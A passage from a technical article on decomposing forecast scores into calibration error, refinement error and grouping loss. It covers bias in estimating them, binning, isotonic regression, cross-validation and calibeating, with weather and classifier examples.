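| 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |

On the Brier score, 64% of the first forecaster's refinement error is avoidable. On log loss it is 53%.

For a strictly proper loss, grouping loss is zero only if C always equals Q. Once we know the forecast, the evidence then doesn't improve our prediction of the outcome. Grouping loss can be zero even when forecasts are miscalibrated, for example when someone says 60% and 40% where the probabilities given the evidence are 90% and 10%.

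Most forecasters have both faults at once. Kull and Flach give an example with eight cases and two measurements, in which the chance of the event depends only on the second measurement. That chance is 100% for two cases and 50% for the other six. Their model uses only the first measurement. It forecasts 90% for four cases, including the two certain ones, and 30% for the other four. The event happens in three of the first four cases and two of the others, so C is 75% and 50%. The Brier score of 0.250 consists of 0.031 of calibration error, 0.031 of grouping loss and 0.188 of irreducible uncertainty. The log loss is 1.035 bits, and the same three parts are 0.129, 0.156 and 0.750. The model has some resolution because the two certain cases happen to have high values on the first measurement.

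Relabelling would remove only the calibration error. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado checked this in a simulation where they knew Q and the event depended on two inputs. Recalibrating a model that used only one input brought its calibration error close to zero and left its grouping loss essentially unchanged. A model that used both inputs had much lower grouping loss.

Sorting the cases more finely usually helps too, but not always. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) considers decision trees, which sort cases into groups by their features and forecast the frequency of the event in each group. In the paper's example, a tree that puts every case in one group has no calibration error, but 0.15 of its total loss of 0.5 is grouping loss. A tree that keeps splitting until it forecasts only 0% or 100% has, in effect, just two groups, and in this example they are much worse than the two groups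 from a single split.

### Does refinement describe only the evidence?

Masnadi-Shirazi raises an objection that, if correct, would mean grouping loss is always zero. The argument starts from rules for rational belief that go back to Richard Cox and E. T. Jaynes.

1. A forecaster should use all the relevant evidence they have, and the same evidence should always lead to the same probability. The forecast is therefore a function of the evidence, and two forecasters with the same evidence should agree.
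2. A forecaster should be responsive, which means that different evidence should lead to different forecasts.
3. The forecast is therefore a one-to-one function of the evidence, and anyone who hears it could work out what the evidence was. The chance of rain given the forecast is then the chance of rain given the evidence, so C equals Q.
4. Refinement error therefore depends only on the evidence, and refinement "has nothing to do with how good the forecaster is".

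Masnadi-Shirazi gives the example of an air pressure reading after which it rains 70% of the time. A forecaster who responds to it with 100% is miscalibrated and no more refined than one who responds with 70%, because assigning a more extreme probability to the same evidence doesn't lower refinement error. Masnadi-Shirazi concludes that comparing refinement makes sense only between forecasters who use different kinds of evidence, such as air pressure and water temperature.

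Step 3 follows from the premises, but the second premise is false of real forecasters. The forecaster who says 50% every day gives the same forecast for both barometer readings, so a listener can't tell which reading the forecaster saw. The three forecasters in the table have the same barometer and are all calibrated, yet their refinement errors differ by a factor of almost three.

It is also unreasonable to require a different forecast whenever the evidence differs. If rain is equally frequent after two different pressure readings, a good forecaster should give the same forecast after both. Evidence also usually consists of many measurements, while the forecast is a single number, often rounded. A more sensible requirement would be different forecasts for days with different chances of rain. That would be enough to make C equal to Q, but we can't assume that forecasters meet it, because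 doing so is the skill that refinement is supposed to measure.

The 50% forecaster is irrational, as one could argue from the first premise, because they ignore the barometer. Refinement error detects this fault, but calibration doesn't. Masnadi-Shirazi is right about the part of refinement error that is irreducible uncertainty, which is a property of the evidence and is the same for everyone who has it. Among forecasters who all use their evidence perfectly, refinement differs only because their evidence differs.

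### Irreducible given what?

Suppose a satellite image would have given us more information than the barometer. On four-fifths of the 90% days, the image shows that rain is certain, and on the remaining fifth it lowers the chance to 50%. On four-fifths of the 10% days, it rules out rain, and on the remaining fifth it raises the chance to 50%. Someone with both the barometer and the image would be uncertain on only a fifth of all days. The next table shows how much of the refinement error of the forecaster who always says 50% is lost information and how much is irreducible uncertainty, depending on which evidence we count as available.

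| Evidence counted as available | Grouping loss, Brier | Irreducible, Brier | Grouping loss (bits) | Irreducible (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Barometer | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| Barometer and satellite image | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| Tomorrow's weather | 0.25 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |

The forecasts and their refinement error are the same in every row, and only the standard of comparison changes. If the standard is someone with no instruments, 50% is the best possible forecast and all of the refinement error is irreducible uncertainty, but if the standard is a clairvoyant, all of it is lost information.

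Charpentier and Fernandes Machado make this point by adding another level to the chain, a state of the world that the forecaster can't observe. The uncertainty that was irreducible given the evidence then splits again, into a part that knowing this hidden state would remove and a part that would remain. If the satellite image is the hidden state, the 0.09 splits into 0.04 and 0.05.

So we can't say how much of the error is the forecaster's fault until we state what the forecaster could have known. For a weather service, a fair standard might be the readings that reached its office by the time of the forecast. If the service had no satellite image, the 0.04 is a reason to buy one rather than to criticize the staff. Dawid's doubts about a "true" chance of rain don't undermine this standard, because Q is only the chance given some stated evidence.

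### Estimating grouping loss in trained classifiers

We can estimate Q by counting when the evidence is a barometer with only two readings, but not when the evidence is detailed, because no two days, patients or photographs are exactly alike. Each case would form its own group, so Q would seem to be 0% or 100% every time, and all refinement error would look like grouping loss.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, get round this by estimating a lower bound. Suppose we divide the cases that received a forecast of about 70% into two regions according to their features, with the same number of cases in each. If the event happens in 60% of the cases in one region and 80% in the other, the forecast has grouped together cases with different chances. The variance between the regions is 0.1² = 0.01, so the Brier grouping loss for this forecast is at least 0.01. This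 is only a lower bound because chances may also vary within each region. Using more regions, or choosing them better, brings the bound closer to the true value.

To choose the regions, the method uses half of the data to grow a decision tree that looks for differences in frequency. It then measures the frequencies on the other half, so that a split which only fitted chance patterns gets no credit. Two corrections are still necessary:

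- Small regions differ by luck even if every case has the same chance. With 50 cases in each region, the sampling correction lowers the 0.01 in the example to 0.008.
- Classifiers rarely repeat a forecast exactly, so the method puts nearby forecasts in one bin. Some of the variation within a bin comes from this binning and not from the classifier, and the method subtracts an estimate of it.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied this to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each classifier outputs a label for the object in a picture and a confidence score, which is treated as the forecast probability that the label is correct. Most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss on pictures unlike the training data, such as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami.

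| Network | Share of names right | Calibration error | Grouping loss, at least | The same bound after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT B-16 | 30.1% | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| AlexNet | 12.6% | 0.063 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

ConvNeXt Tiny was better calibrated than ViT B-16 before recalibration. Recalibration reduced the calibration error of both to almost zero, and the remaining error was about twice as large for ConvNeXt Tiny. The regions seemed to reflect how realistic a picture was and what kind of artwork it showed. The network was overconfident on some kinds of artwork and underconfident on others, and these errors cancelled in the average.

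On ordinary photographs like those in the training data, the same method found little or no grouping loss. The result was similar for a language model that sorted questions by topic, where the bound was 0.000 on the five topics it had trained on and 0.015 on five new ones. Grouping loss therefore seems to be mainly a problem when a classifier is used on material unlike its training data.

A lower bound near zero is weaker evidence than a high one, since the tree may have missed the differences. Perez-Lebel and colleagues say that showing a network has little refinement error would also require an upper bound. Their estimate also can't capture information lost before the network's last internal description of the pictures, because they used that description to divide the pictures into regions. AlexNet's low figure may mean only that its internal description is poor, not that it uses the pictures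 well.

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, applied the method to small language models. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of thousands of people and measured its confidence by how consistently it answered when asked again. Confidence matched accuracy fairly well over all the questions and for Americans and French people, but very poorly for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Even so, the lower bound on grouping loss was only about 2% of the Brier score, since an average can be small even when the error for a particular group is large.

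### What the lost information costs

Grouping loss matters to a user only if the lost information would have changed a decision. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, work out how much it can cost someone who already uses calibrated probabilities. Take a farmer with threshold t, and let G be the variance of Q among days with a given forecast. As a share of the preventable loss, the average cost of not knowing Q on those days is at most

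½ × (√(G + (C − t)²) − |C − t|).

When C is at or above t, it is at least G − (1 − C)(C − t) or zero, whichever is larger. A similar formula holds when C is below t.

Suppose farmers who would each lose £100 if rain fell on an unprotected crop rely on the forecaster who says 50% every day, so that G is 0.16. If protection costs £50, then by the formulas the lost information costs each farmer between £16 and £20 a day. The exact figure is £20, because a farmer with the barometer would protect the crop only on the 90% days, and protection and rain losses together would average £30 a day instead of £50. If protection costs £30, the limits are £6 and about £12, and the exact figure is £10. A farmer who can protect the crop for £5 loses nothing by not having the barometer, since protection is worthwhile even when the chance of rain is 10%. The same grouping loss costs farmers most when C is close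 to the threshold.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* also tests whether such estimates are useful in practice, using six language models that detect hate speech in 14 datasets. It measures how much decisions improve when the models are trained further, beyond the improvement from recalibration. Estimates of how much grouping loss harms decisions explain about half of the variation in that additional improvement, while calibration error, the Brier score and AUC each explain a tenth or less.

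The regions used to detect grouping loss can also be used to reduce it. Each forecast is replaced with the frequency of the event among cases in the same region that received that forecast, rather than among all cases that received it. In the hate-speech tests, this required fewer resources than further training but improved decisions less. Chen and colleagues recalibrated their language models separately for each group of questions, which improved both the Brier score and the measured grouping loss.

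## Estimating refinement error from a finite record

Refinement error depends on C, the frequency of rain after each forecast, which has to be estimated from a limited number of days. The obvious method is to group the days by forecast, calculate the fraction of wet days in each group and put these fractions into the formula. This works well for a forecaster who uses a few values hundreds of times each, but it fails completely when the forecasts never repeat, as with many computer models. Each group holds a single day, so every observed frequency is 0% or 100% and every entropy is zero. The estimated refinement error is therefore zero for any such forecaster, even one who picks six-decimal numbers at random, and the whole loss counts as calibration error.

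### Small groups look too certain

The same problem affects small groups in a milder form. If c is the observed frequency of rain in a group of n days, the average of c(1 − c) over many such groups is

C(1 − C) × (1 − 1/n).

On average, the estimate is zero with one day of data, half the right value with two, and 1% too low with a hundred. By chance, c falls above or below C, and because the entropy curve bends downwards, this variation lowers the average entropy.

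Over a whole record of N days, the estimated Brier refinement error is too low on average by the sum of C(1 − C) over the groups, divided by N. For the overconfident forecaster who says 90%, 50% and 10%, the shortfall is 0.0006 with 1,000 days. With ten days, split 4, 2 and 4 among those forecasts, it is 0.057, so the average estimate is 0.121 and the true value is 0.178. The estimated calibration error is too high on average by the same amount.

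For log loss, the entropy of a group of n days is too low by about 1/(2n) nats, where a nat is 1.44 bits. With K groups, refinement error is therefore too low by about K/(2N) nats. The uncertainty term is too low by 1/(2N), so resolution, which is the mutual information between forecast and outcome, is too high by about

(K − 1)/(2N) nats.

With 10 groups and 100 days this is 0.045 nats, or about 0.065 bits. Someone who chose among ten forecasts at random would appear to supply that much information on average, and more than 0.12 bits about one time in twenty. By comparison, the overconfident forecaster's true resolution is 0.222 bits. The approximation requires groups with a fair number of both wet and dry days, and is inaccurate when most groups contain only one or two days.

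Jochen Bröcker's *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* compares the decomposition of the average score in a record with the decomposition of its long-run expectation. The first gives too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could achieve. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) corrects the Brier terms. For refinement error, the correction amounts to multiplying each group's c(1 − c) by n/(n − 1), which exactly cancels the factor above. The correction is undefined for a group with only one day, because n − 1 is then zero.

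No exact correction exists for log loss, because the average of anything we calculate from n yes-or-no outcomes is a polynomial in C of degree at most n. The Brier entropy, C(1 − C), is a polynomial of degree 2, so we can estimate it without bias from two days, but Shannon entropy isn't a polynomial, so no number of days is enough. For log loss, subtracting (K − 1)/(2N) from the estimated resolution removes most, but not all, of the bias when the groups are large. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) use the same classical result about polynomials to show that the average absolute gap between forecasts and C has no unbiased estimator.

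### Wide bins hide information

When forecasts rarely repeat, analysts usually put neighbouring values into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and treat each bin as a group. But the Brier decomposition originally assumed that all forecasts in a group were identical, as Stephenson and colleagues (2008) point out in *Two extra components in the Brier score decomposition*. Forecasts within a bin differ, so the decomposition's three terms no longer add up to the Brier score. Two extra components, one for the variance of the forecasts within bins and one for their covariance with the outcomes, make up the difference.

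Binning merges labels, which raises refinement error if C varies within a bin. Wide bins therefore make the estimate too high. Narrow bins hold few days, which makes the estimate too low. A calibrated forecaster who uses every probability from 0% to 100% equally often has a true Brier refinement error of 0.167. The table shows the estimates for this forecaster from a record of 100 days, divided equally among the bins.

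| Bins | Days per bin | Refinement error after binning, with unlimited data | Average estimate from 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.188 | 0.184 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.172 | 0.165 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.168 | 0.151 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.167 | 0 |

The estimate with four bins is close to the true value because the two errors happen to cancel. For a real forecaster, we don't know how many bins would make them cancel.

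Dimitriadis and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts at Niamey, in Niger, and the diagrams changed drastically between 9, 10 and 11 bins. They also show that a fixed number of bins generally gives the wrong answer, however long the record. Ideally, the number of bins grows in proportion to the cube root of the number of days, which would mean about 5 bins for 100 days and 10 for 1,000.

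### Recalibrating with isotonic regression

Refinement error is the lowest average loss that relabelling can reach, so we can also estimate it by fitting a relabelling to the record and measuring the loss that remains. The estimate depends on which relabellings we allow. If we allow every relabelling and no forecast in the record repeats, the best one gives 100% to every wet day and 0% to every dry day, so the estimate is again zero.

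Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression, which allows only relabellings that never fall as the forecast rises. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the best of these. It sorts the days by forecast and takes each day's outcome, 0% or 100%, as the first estimate of C. Wherever the estimate falls from one day or group to the next, the algorithm pools the two and gives both their joint frequency of rain. It repeats this until the estimates never fall.

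Here is a record of ten days, five of them wet.

| Forecast | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Start | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pool 20% and 30% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Add 40% to that pool | 0% | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
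| Pool 55% and 65% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The estimates no longer decrease anywhere, so the algorithm stops. It has in effect produced four bins without anyone having to choose their number or edges. The decomposition can then be computed from three average losses.

| Forecasts | Brier score | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| As issued | 0.162 | 0.690 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.117 | 0.475 |
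| Base rate every day | 0.250 | 1.000 |

On the Brier score, the estimated refinement error is 0.117, calibration error is 0.045, and resolution is 0.133. On log loss, the corresponding values are 0.475, 0.215, and 0.525 bits.

The best non-falling relabelling is the same for every proper loss, so we need to fit it only once. The estimated calibration error and resolution can never be negative, as they can be with some other recalibration methods. If C already rises with the forecast, the algorithm leaves it unchanged and the Brier terms are the same as Murphy's, so the overconfident forecaster's refinement error is still 0.178.

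At Niamey, Dimitriadis and colleagues used it to compare four sources of forecasts from July to September 2016. The uncertainty was 0.244.

| Source of forecasts | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre's ensemble of weather simulations | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.200 |
| The same ensemble, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.214 |
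| Climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.212 |
| Statistical model of past data | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.188 |

The European ensemble is among the best in the world, but its unadjusted probabilities did worse here than the base rate. The main problem was calibration, since the ensemble's estimated resolution was higher than that of the climatology forecasts.

Assuming that C never decreases keeps the estimate stable, but it hides any cases where the forecaster gives higher probabilities to less likely events. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* also warns that forcing a relabelling to be monotone or smooth may reduce resolution when forecasts are coarse.

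### Fitting on some days and scoring on others

In the ten-day record, the relabelled forecasts are certain on five days and right on all of them. We shouldn't expect that to continue. The relabelling looks good partly because we scored it on the same outcomes we used to fit it.

On average, isotonic regression overstates the resolution of a forecaster who knows nothing and never repeats a value. If days are independent and rain has a 50% chance, it gives this forecaster an average Brier resolution of 0.048 from ten days and 0.010 from a hundred, although the true value is zero. Sorting the hundred days into ten bins of ten would give 0.0225, so isotonic regression overstates resolution much less than ordinary binning does. For 86 days like those at Niamey, isotonic regression would give this forecaster about 0.011. That is almost as large as the gap of 0.014 between the raw and the corrected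 ensemble, so the gap is weak evidence that the correction lost information.

The remedy is to fit the relabelling on some days and score it on others. In cross-validation, we divide the record into, say, five parts, fit on four, score on the fifth, and repeat until we have scored every part. This way, we score every day with a relabelling fitted only to other days.

Cross-validation reverses the direction of the error, because on new days a relabelling g that doesn't match C exactly adds the average of d(g, C) to the estimated refinement error. On average, it therefore overestimates refinement error and underestimates calibration error, as Berta, Braun and colleagues prove. For the Brier score and a group of n days, the two errors are equal in size and opposite in direction. Scoring the observed frequency on the same days gives an average of C(1 − C)(1 − 1/n), and scoring it on new days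 gives C(1 − C)(1 + 1/n). With four, two and four days in the groups, the average estimate of the overconfident forecaster's refinement error is 0.121 on the same days and 0.235 on new ones. The true value, 0.178, is halfway between them.

Log loss is infinite if isotonic regression has relabelled a forecast as 0% and it then rains on a day held back for scoring. One way to avoid this is to keep the estimates away from 0% and 100%, for example by using (r + 1)/(n + 2) for r wet days out of n, as Dawid's counting forecaster does.

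Berta and colleagues tested both approaches on 176 real classifiers that answer yes-or-no questions. C can't be observed in real data, so they fitted a separate model to each classifier's record, treated its output as the true C, and drew new outcomes from it. They then estimated the average absolute gap between the forecasts and C. Most methods that fitted and scored on the same cases overestimated this gap in 69% to 98% of trials, while the cross-validated methods overestimated it in 13% to 34%.

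Even the best cross-validated method typically recovered only 37% of the true squared gap, which is the Brier calibration error, and the rest was counted as refinement error. The missed amount was small, because the classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median absolute gap of about one percentage point.

Every cross-validated estimate of refinement error is too high on average, so a lower estimate usually means a better relabelling. Berta and colleagues use this to choose between methods. But trying many methods and keeping the lowest estimate brings back some of the downward bias, so it is safer to keep a last part of the record for the final score.

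### More than two outcomes

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for sun, cloud and rain. C is then a list of three frequencies, which we have to estimate for each combination of probabilities. Even if the forecaster rounds to multiples of 10%, there are 66 possible forecasts, compared with 11 for a yes-or-no event. With ten outcomes there are 92,378, too many for binning to work. Isotonic regression doesn't carry over directly either, because lists of probabilities have no natural order from low to high.

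A common shortcut is to treat each outcome as a separate yes-or-no event and group cases only by the probability given to that outcome. This measures a different quantity and can make refinement error look higher, because it discards the information in the other probabilities.

Kernel estimators keep the whole list and estimate C for one case by averaging the outcomes of all the other cases, giving more weight to those with similar forecasts. The bandwidth determines how quickly the weight falls with distance, and choosing it involves the same tradeoff as choosing the width of a bin. In *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration*, Zhou, Popordanoska and Blaschko (2026) show that, for the Brier score, random error in the estimate of C adds its variance to calibration error and subtracts the same amount from refinement error. If the estimates of C have a standard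 deviation of 10 percentage points, calibration error comes out 0.01 too high and refinement error 0.01 too low. The sum is unaffected, so a correct total doesn't show that the parts are correct.

A standard way to choose the bandwidth is by how well it describes the distribution of the forecasts. Zhou and colleagues find that this makes the bandwidth far too narrow, so each estimate of C nearly equals the outcome of the closest case and the estimated refinement error falls back towards zero. They instead choose the bandwidth for which calibration error plus refinement error, estimated case by case, best matches the observed loss. For a yes-or-no event with forecast x and outcome y, the mismatch is (1 − 2x) times the difference between the estimated C and y. If we square the mismatches, the method is a form of cross-validation that gives the most weight to extreme forecasts and none to forecasts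 of 50%.

*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) also uses a risk to compare estimators of squared calibration error. According to Zhou and colleagues, computing time grows with the cube of the number of cases for that approach and with the square for theirs.

The next table shows how fast the mean squared error of the estimated C falls as the number of cases N grows. The rate depends on the forecasts. For the Brier score on new cases, this error is also the amount by which refinement error is overestimated. The first two rows come from results that Dimitriadis and colleagues collected. The kernel rates are standard results for a smoothly varying C and the best possible bandwidth.

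| Forecasts and method | Error falls like | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no event, a few repeated values | 1/N | 2 times as much |
| Yes-or-no event, continuous values, isotonic regression | 1/N^(2/3) | 2.8 times |
| Yes-or-no event, continuous values, kernel | 1/N^(4/5) | 2.4 times |
| Ten outcomes, kernel | 1/N^(4/13) | 9.5 times |

With many outcomes, starting from a simple, roughly correct adjustment helps. Berta and colleagues recommend a relabelling that adjusts the classifier's confidence with a single number, then uses decision trees to correct the remaining error. On 168 classifiers with 3 to 26 outcomes, this method typically recovered 30% of the squared calibration error, compared with 4% to 14% for simpler corrections alone. Kernel estimators fitted and scored on the same cases overestimated calibration error in 99% of trials.

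### Is the difference between two forecasters real?

If two forecasters predicted the same events, we can compare them day by day. We relabel each forecaster's predictions, calculate both losses for each of the N days, and subtract one forecaster's loss from the other's. The average of these differences is the difference in refinement error. It is also the difference in resolution with the sign reversed, because the uncertainty term is the same for both forecasters. If the days are independent, the standard error of the average is approximately the standard deviation of the daily differences divided by √N, and the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval.

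Showing which of two forecasters has the lower refinement error can take a long record. Suppose X always says 80% or 20%, while Y is certain on 30% of days and says 50% on the rest. Their Brier refinement errors are 0.160 and 0.175. If their daily losses are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of their daily difference is 0.27, and the true gap reaches 1.96 standard errors after about 1,200 days. With log loss, Y's error is lower by 0.022 bits, and the same threshold takes about 6,800 days.

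This calculation treats the relabellings as if we had known them in advance. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) shows when that is valid. It relabels with a straight line, replacing each forecast x with a + bx, where a and b are chosen to minimise the loss. The loss is almost flat near its minimum, so small errors in a and b hardly change it. In a long record, their effect is negligible compared with the random variation in which days were wet.

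The exception is a forecaster with no resolution. The best line is then flat, the relabelled forecasts all equal the base rate, and estimated resolution differs from zero only because of errors in a and b. The usual normal approximation fails in this case. Dimitriadis and Puke therefore declare a difference only if the normal test finds one and a separate test shows that at least one of the forecasters has some resolution. Because either forecaster could pass the separate test, they double the smaller of its two p-values. They also allow for dependence between successive days, which matters for weather because wet days come in spells.

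They chose a straight line because isotonic regression overfits and its behaviour in such tests is still unclear, particularly when days are dependent. A line is enough for the overconfident forecaster, whose calibrated probabilities are exactly 12.5% + 0.75x. But it would show no resolution for a forecaster who says 50% before every wet day and either 0% or 100%, equally often, before dry ones. If C follows a curve, the test compares only the part of each forecaster's resolution that a line can capture, although one can add terms such as x².

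Testing resolution separately can reveal differences that are hard to detect in the total loss. Dimitriadis and Puke simulated records of 500 forecasts in which two forecasters differed only in resolution, and their test detected the difference more often than the standard test of total loss did. They also compared one-year-ahead forecasts of American inflation by professional forecasters and by consumers, over 154 quarters from 1982 to 2020. These were forecasts of a quantity rather than a probability, and the loss was squared error. The professionals' total loss was lower, but not significantly. The two groups were about equally well calibrated, but the professionals had significantly higher resolution.

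For other relabellings, we can get a rough interval by resampling. We draw days at random from the record, with replacement, until we have as many as before, keeping both forecasts and the outcome of each day together. We then repeat the whole estimate, including the relabelling, and do all this a thousand times to see how much the difference varies. With cross-validation, all copies of a day must go into the same part of the record, or we will again fit the relabelling to outcomes that we score it on. If wet days come in spells, drawing single days makes the interval too narrow, so we draw blocks of consecutive days instead.

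## Does better calibration cost refinement?

Pohle suggests that forecasters may often face a trade-off between high resolution and low calibration error. Whether they do depends on what "trade-off" means. Calibration error and refinement error add up to the loss, so if two forecasters have the same loss, the one with less calibration error must have more refinement error. This follows from the addition alone and doesn't show that improving calibration makes refinement worse. Correcting a forecaster's probabilities keeps them just as informative, as long as different forecasts stay different. But a forecaster can also become calibrated by giving a single forecast to days that used to get several, and this loses information.

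### Equal losses with different faults

Here are three forecasters in a place where half the days are wet. Their Brier scores are almost the same.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% before every wet day, 43% before every dry day | 0.185 | 0 | 0.185 |
| 90%, 50% and 10% (the running example) | 0.008 | 0.178 | 0.186 |
| 75% or 25%, equally often and calibrated | 0 | 0.188 | 0.188 |

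Among forecasters with a Brier score of about 0.19, those with less calibration error must have more refinement error. This pattern comes from how we chose the forecasters, and it doesn't mean that any of them would lose refinement by improving their calibration. The forecaster who says 57% and 43% could change these to 100% and 0% and get a Brier score of 0.

### Relabelling is free, but merging is not

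The overconfident forecaster in the running example can become calibrated in several ways.

| Forecasts | Calibration error, Brier | Refinement error, Brier | Brier score | Calibration error (bits) | Refinement error (bits) | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As issued: 90%, 50%, 10% | 0.008 | 0.178 | 0.186 | 0.051 | 0.778 | 0.829 |
| Relabelled: 80%, 50%, 20% | 0 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0 | 0.778 | 0.778 |
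| Merged: 70% for the 90% and 50% days, 20% for the rest | 0 | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Relabelling removes the calibration error and changes nothing else. Merging the 90% and 50% days also makes the forecasts perfectly calibrated, but listeners can no longer tell days with an 80% chance of rain from days with a 50% chance. Losing that distinction raises the Brier score by 0.012, while the better calibration lowers it by only 0.008, so the forecaster does worse than before. On log loss, losing the distinction adds 0.040 bits and the better calibration removes 0.051, so the forecaster does better than before, though still worse than with relabelling.

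For the Brier score, the cost of merging two groups is

(w₁w₂/(w₁ + w₂)) × (C₁ − C₂)²,

where w₁ and w₂ are their shares of all days. Here it is (0.4 × 0.2/0.6) × 0.3² = 0.012. The cost is zero if it rains equally often in both groups, so relabelling with C does no harm even when it gives two groups the same label.

Merging groups can still make sense when the forecaster has to learn the labels from past weather, because a larger group gives a more reliable frequency. Suppose the forecaster labels each group with its frequency of rain in a past record. With a record of ten days, split 4, 2 and 4 among the three groups, merging the first two improves the average Brier score on new days from 0.235 to 0.225. With a hundred days, merging worsens the score from 0.184 to 0.194. In this example merging helps only if the record is shorter than about 18 days.

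### Sharpness subject to calibration

The sharpness principle of Gneiting and colleagues is that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. According to Pohle, they were criticising the practice of judging a predicted distribution only by whether outcomes fall evenly across it (for example, whether a tenth of them fall in its lowest tenth). This checks calibration but not how informative the forecasts are.

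The principle works well among the calibrated forecasts in the table. Their variance, which measures sharpness, is 0.072 after relabelling, 0.060 after merging and zero for the constant forecast, so the sharpest forecasts also have the lowest loss.

But "subject to calibration" can do harm if someone uses it to exclude uncalibrated forecasts before comparing the rest. Suppose a weather service has to choose between the original forecasts and the merged ones. The original forecasts fail the calibration test, so the service chooses the merged ones, although their Brier score is higher, and therefore worse. The service can avoid this by relabelling the forecasts before it compares them. The relabelled original forecasts pass the test and have a lower Brier score than the merged ones.

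### Calibration without knowledge

All of this assumes the forecaster knows the calibrated probabilities. In practice, the forecaster must issue each forecast before anyone knows how often it will rain on days with that forecast, and that frequency may keep changing.

A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can't be sure of being calibrated. An opponent who knows the rule and controls the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then differ from C by at least 50 percentage points, so the Brier calibration error would be at least 0.25.

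In 1998 Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing forecasts at random, provided that the opponent has to choose the weather before the draw. One simple method uses only multiples of 10%. Suppose it has rained on 46% of the days with a forecast of 40%, and on 48% of those with a forecast of 50%. The lower forecast has been 6 points too low and the higher one 2 points too high. The forecaster now says 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4, so the two errors cancel on average. There is always a pair of neighbouring values with errors in opposite directions, or a single value without an error, because a forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low.

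This method requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes, but no knowledge of meteorology. Foster and Hart still consider calibration useful, but they see expertise as the ability to sort the days well, and they treat a low refinement error as evidence of it.

If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who says 80% before every wet day and 30% before every dry day has a Brier score of (0.04 + 0.09)/2 = 0.065, all of it from calibration error. Replacing this forecaster with a calibrated one who always says 50% would worsen the score to 0.25, almost four times as high.

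Foster and Hart imagine a climate in which rain usually lasts exactly two days. The chance of more rain is 90% after a dry day and then a wet one, and 10% after two wet days in a row. A forecaster who always gives one forecast in the first situation and a different one in the second has a refinement error of 0.09 on those days, whatever the two forecasts are. If rain instead comes independently each day with a 50% chance, nobody can get much below 0.25 in a long record without using a very large number of different forecasts. Refinement error is automatically zero when no forecast repeats, so a low error is evidence of expertise only if the forecaster uses few different forecasts compared with the number of days.

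### Calibeating

Foster and Hart ask whether a forecaster can gain calibration without losing expertise. In hindsight, this only requires replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the days it was given. To do it day by day, they propose taking a reference forecaster's forecast for today, finding all the past days with the same forecast, and forecasting the frequency of rain on those days. They call this "calibeating", because it beats the reference forecaster by the amount of that forecaster's calibration error.

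With alternating weather, the calibeater has no record to use on the first two days and can forecast 50%, for a loss of 0.25 each day. On the third day the reference forecaster says 80% again. It rained the last time the forecast was 80%, so the calibeater forecasts 100%. That forecast and all its later ones are perfect. After eight days the calibeater's total loss is 0.50, and the reference forecaster's is 0.52.

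The rule takes longer to help when the weather is less regular. Suppose four of the first five days on which the overconfident forecaster says 90% are wet.

| Day with a forecast of 90% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | wet | wet | dry | wet | wet |
| Calibeater's forecast | 50% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 75% |
| Calibeater's Brier score | 0.250 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.111 | 0.063 |
| Increase in the best total in hindsight | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.083 | 0.050 |

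The last row concerns the lowest total loss a single label could have achieved so far. After five days the best label is 80%, with a total of 0.80. The calibeater's total is 1.42, much worse than the 0.85 of the reference forecaster who kept saying 90%.

But the calibeater's disadvantage grows more and more slowly. Foster and Hart prove that for any sequence of weather and forecasts,

0 ≤ calibeater's Brier score − reference forecaster's refinement error ≤ M(ln t + 1)/t,

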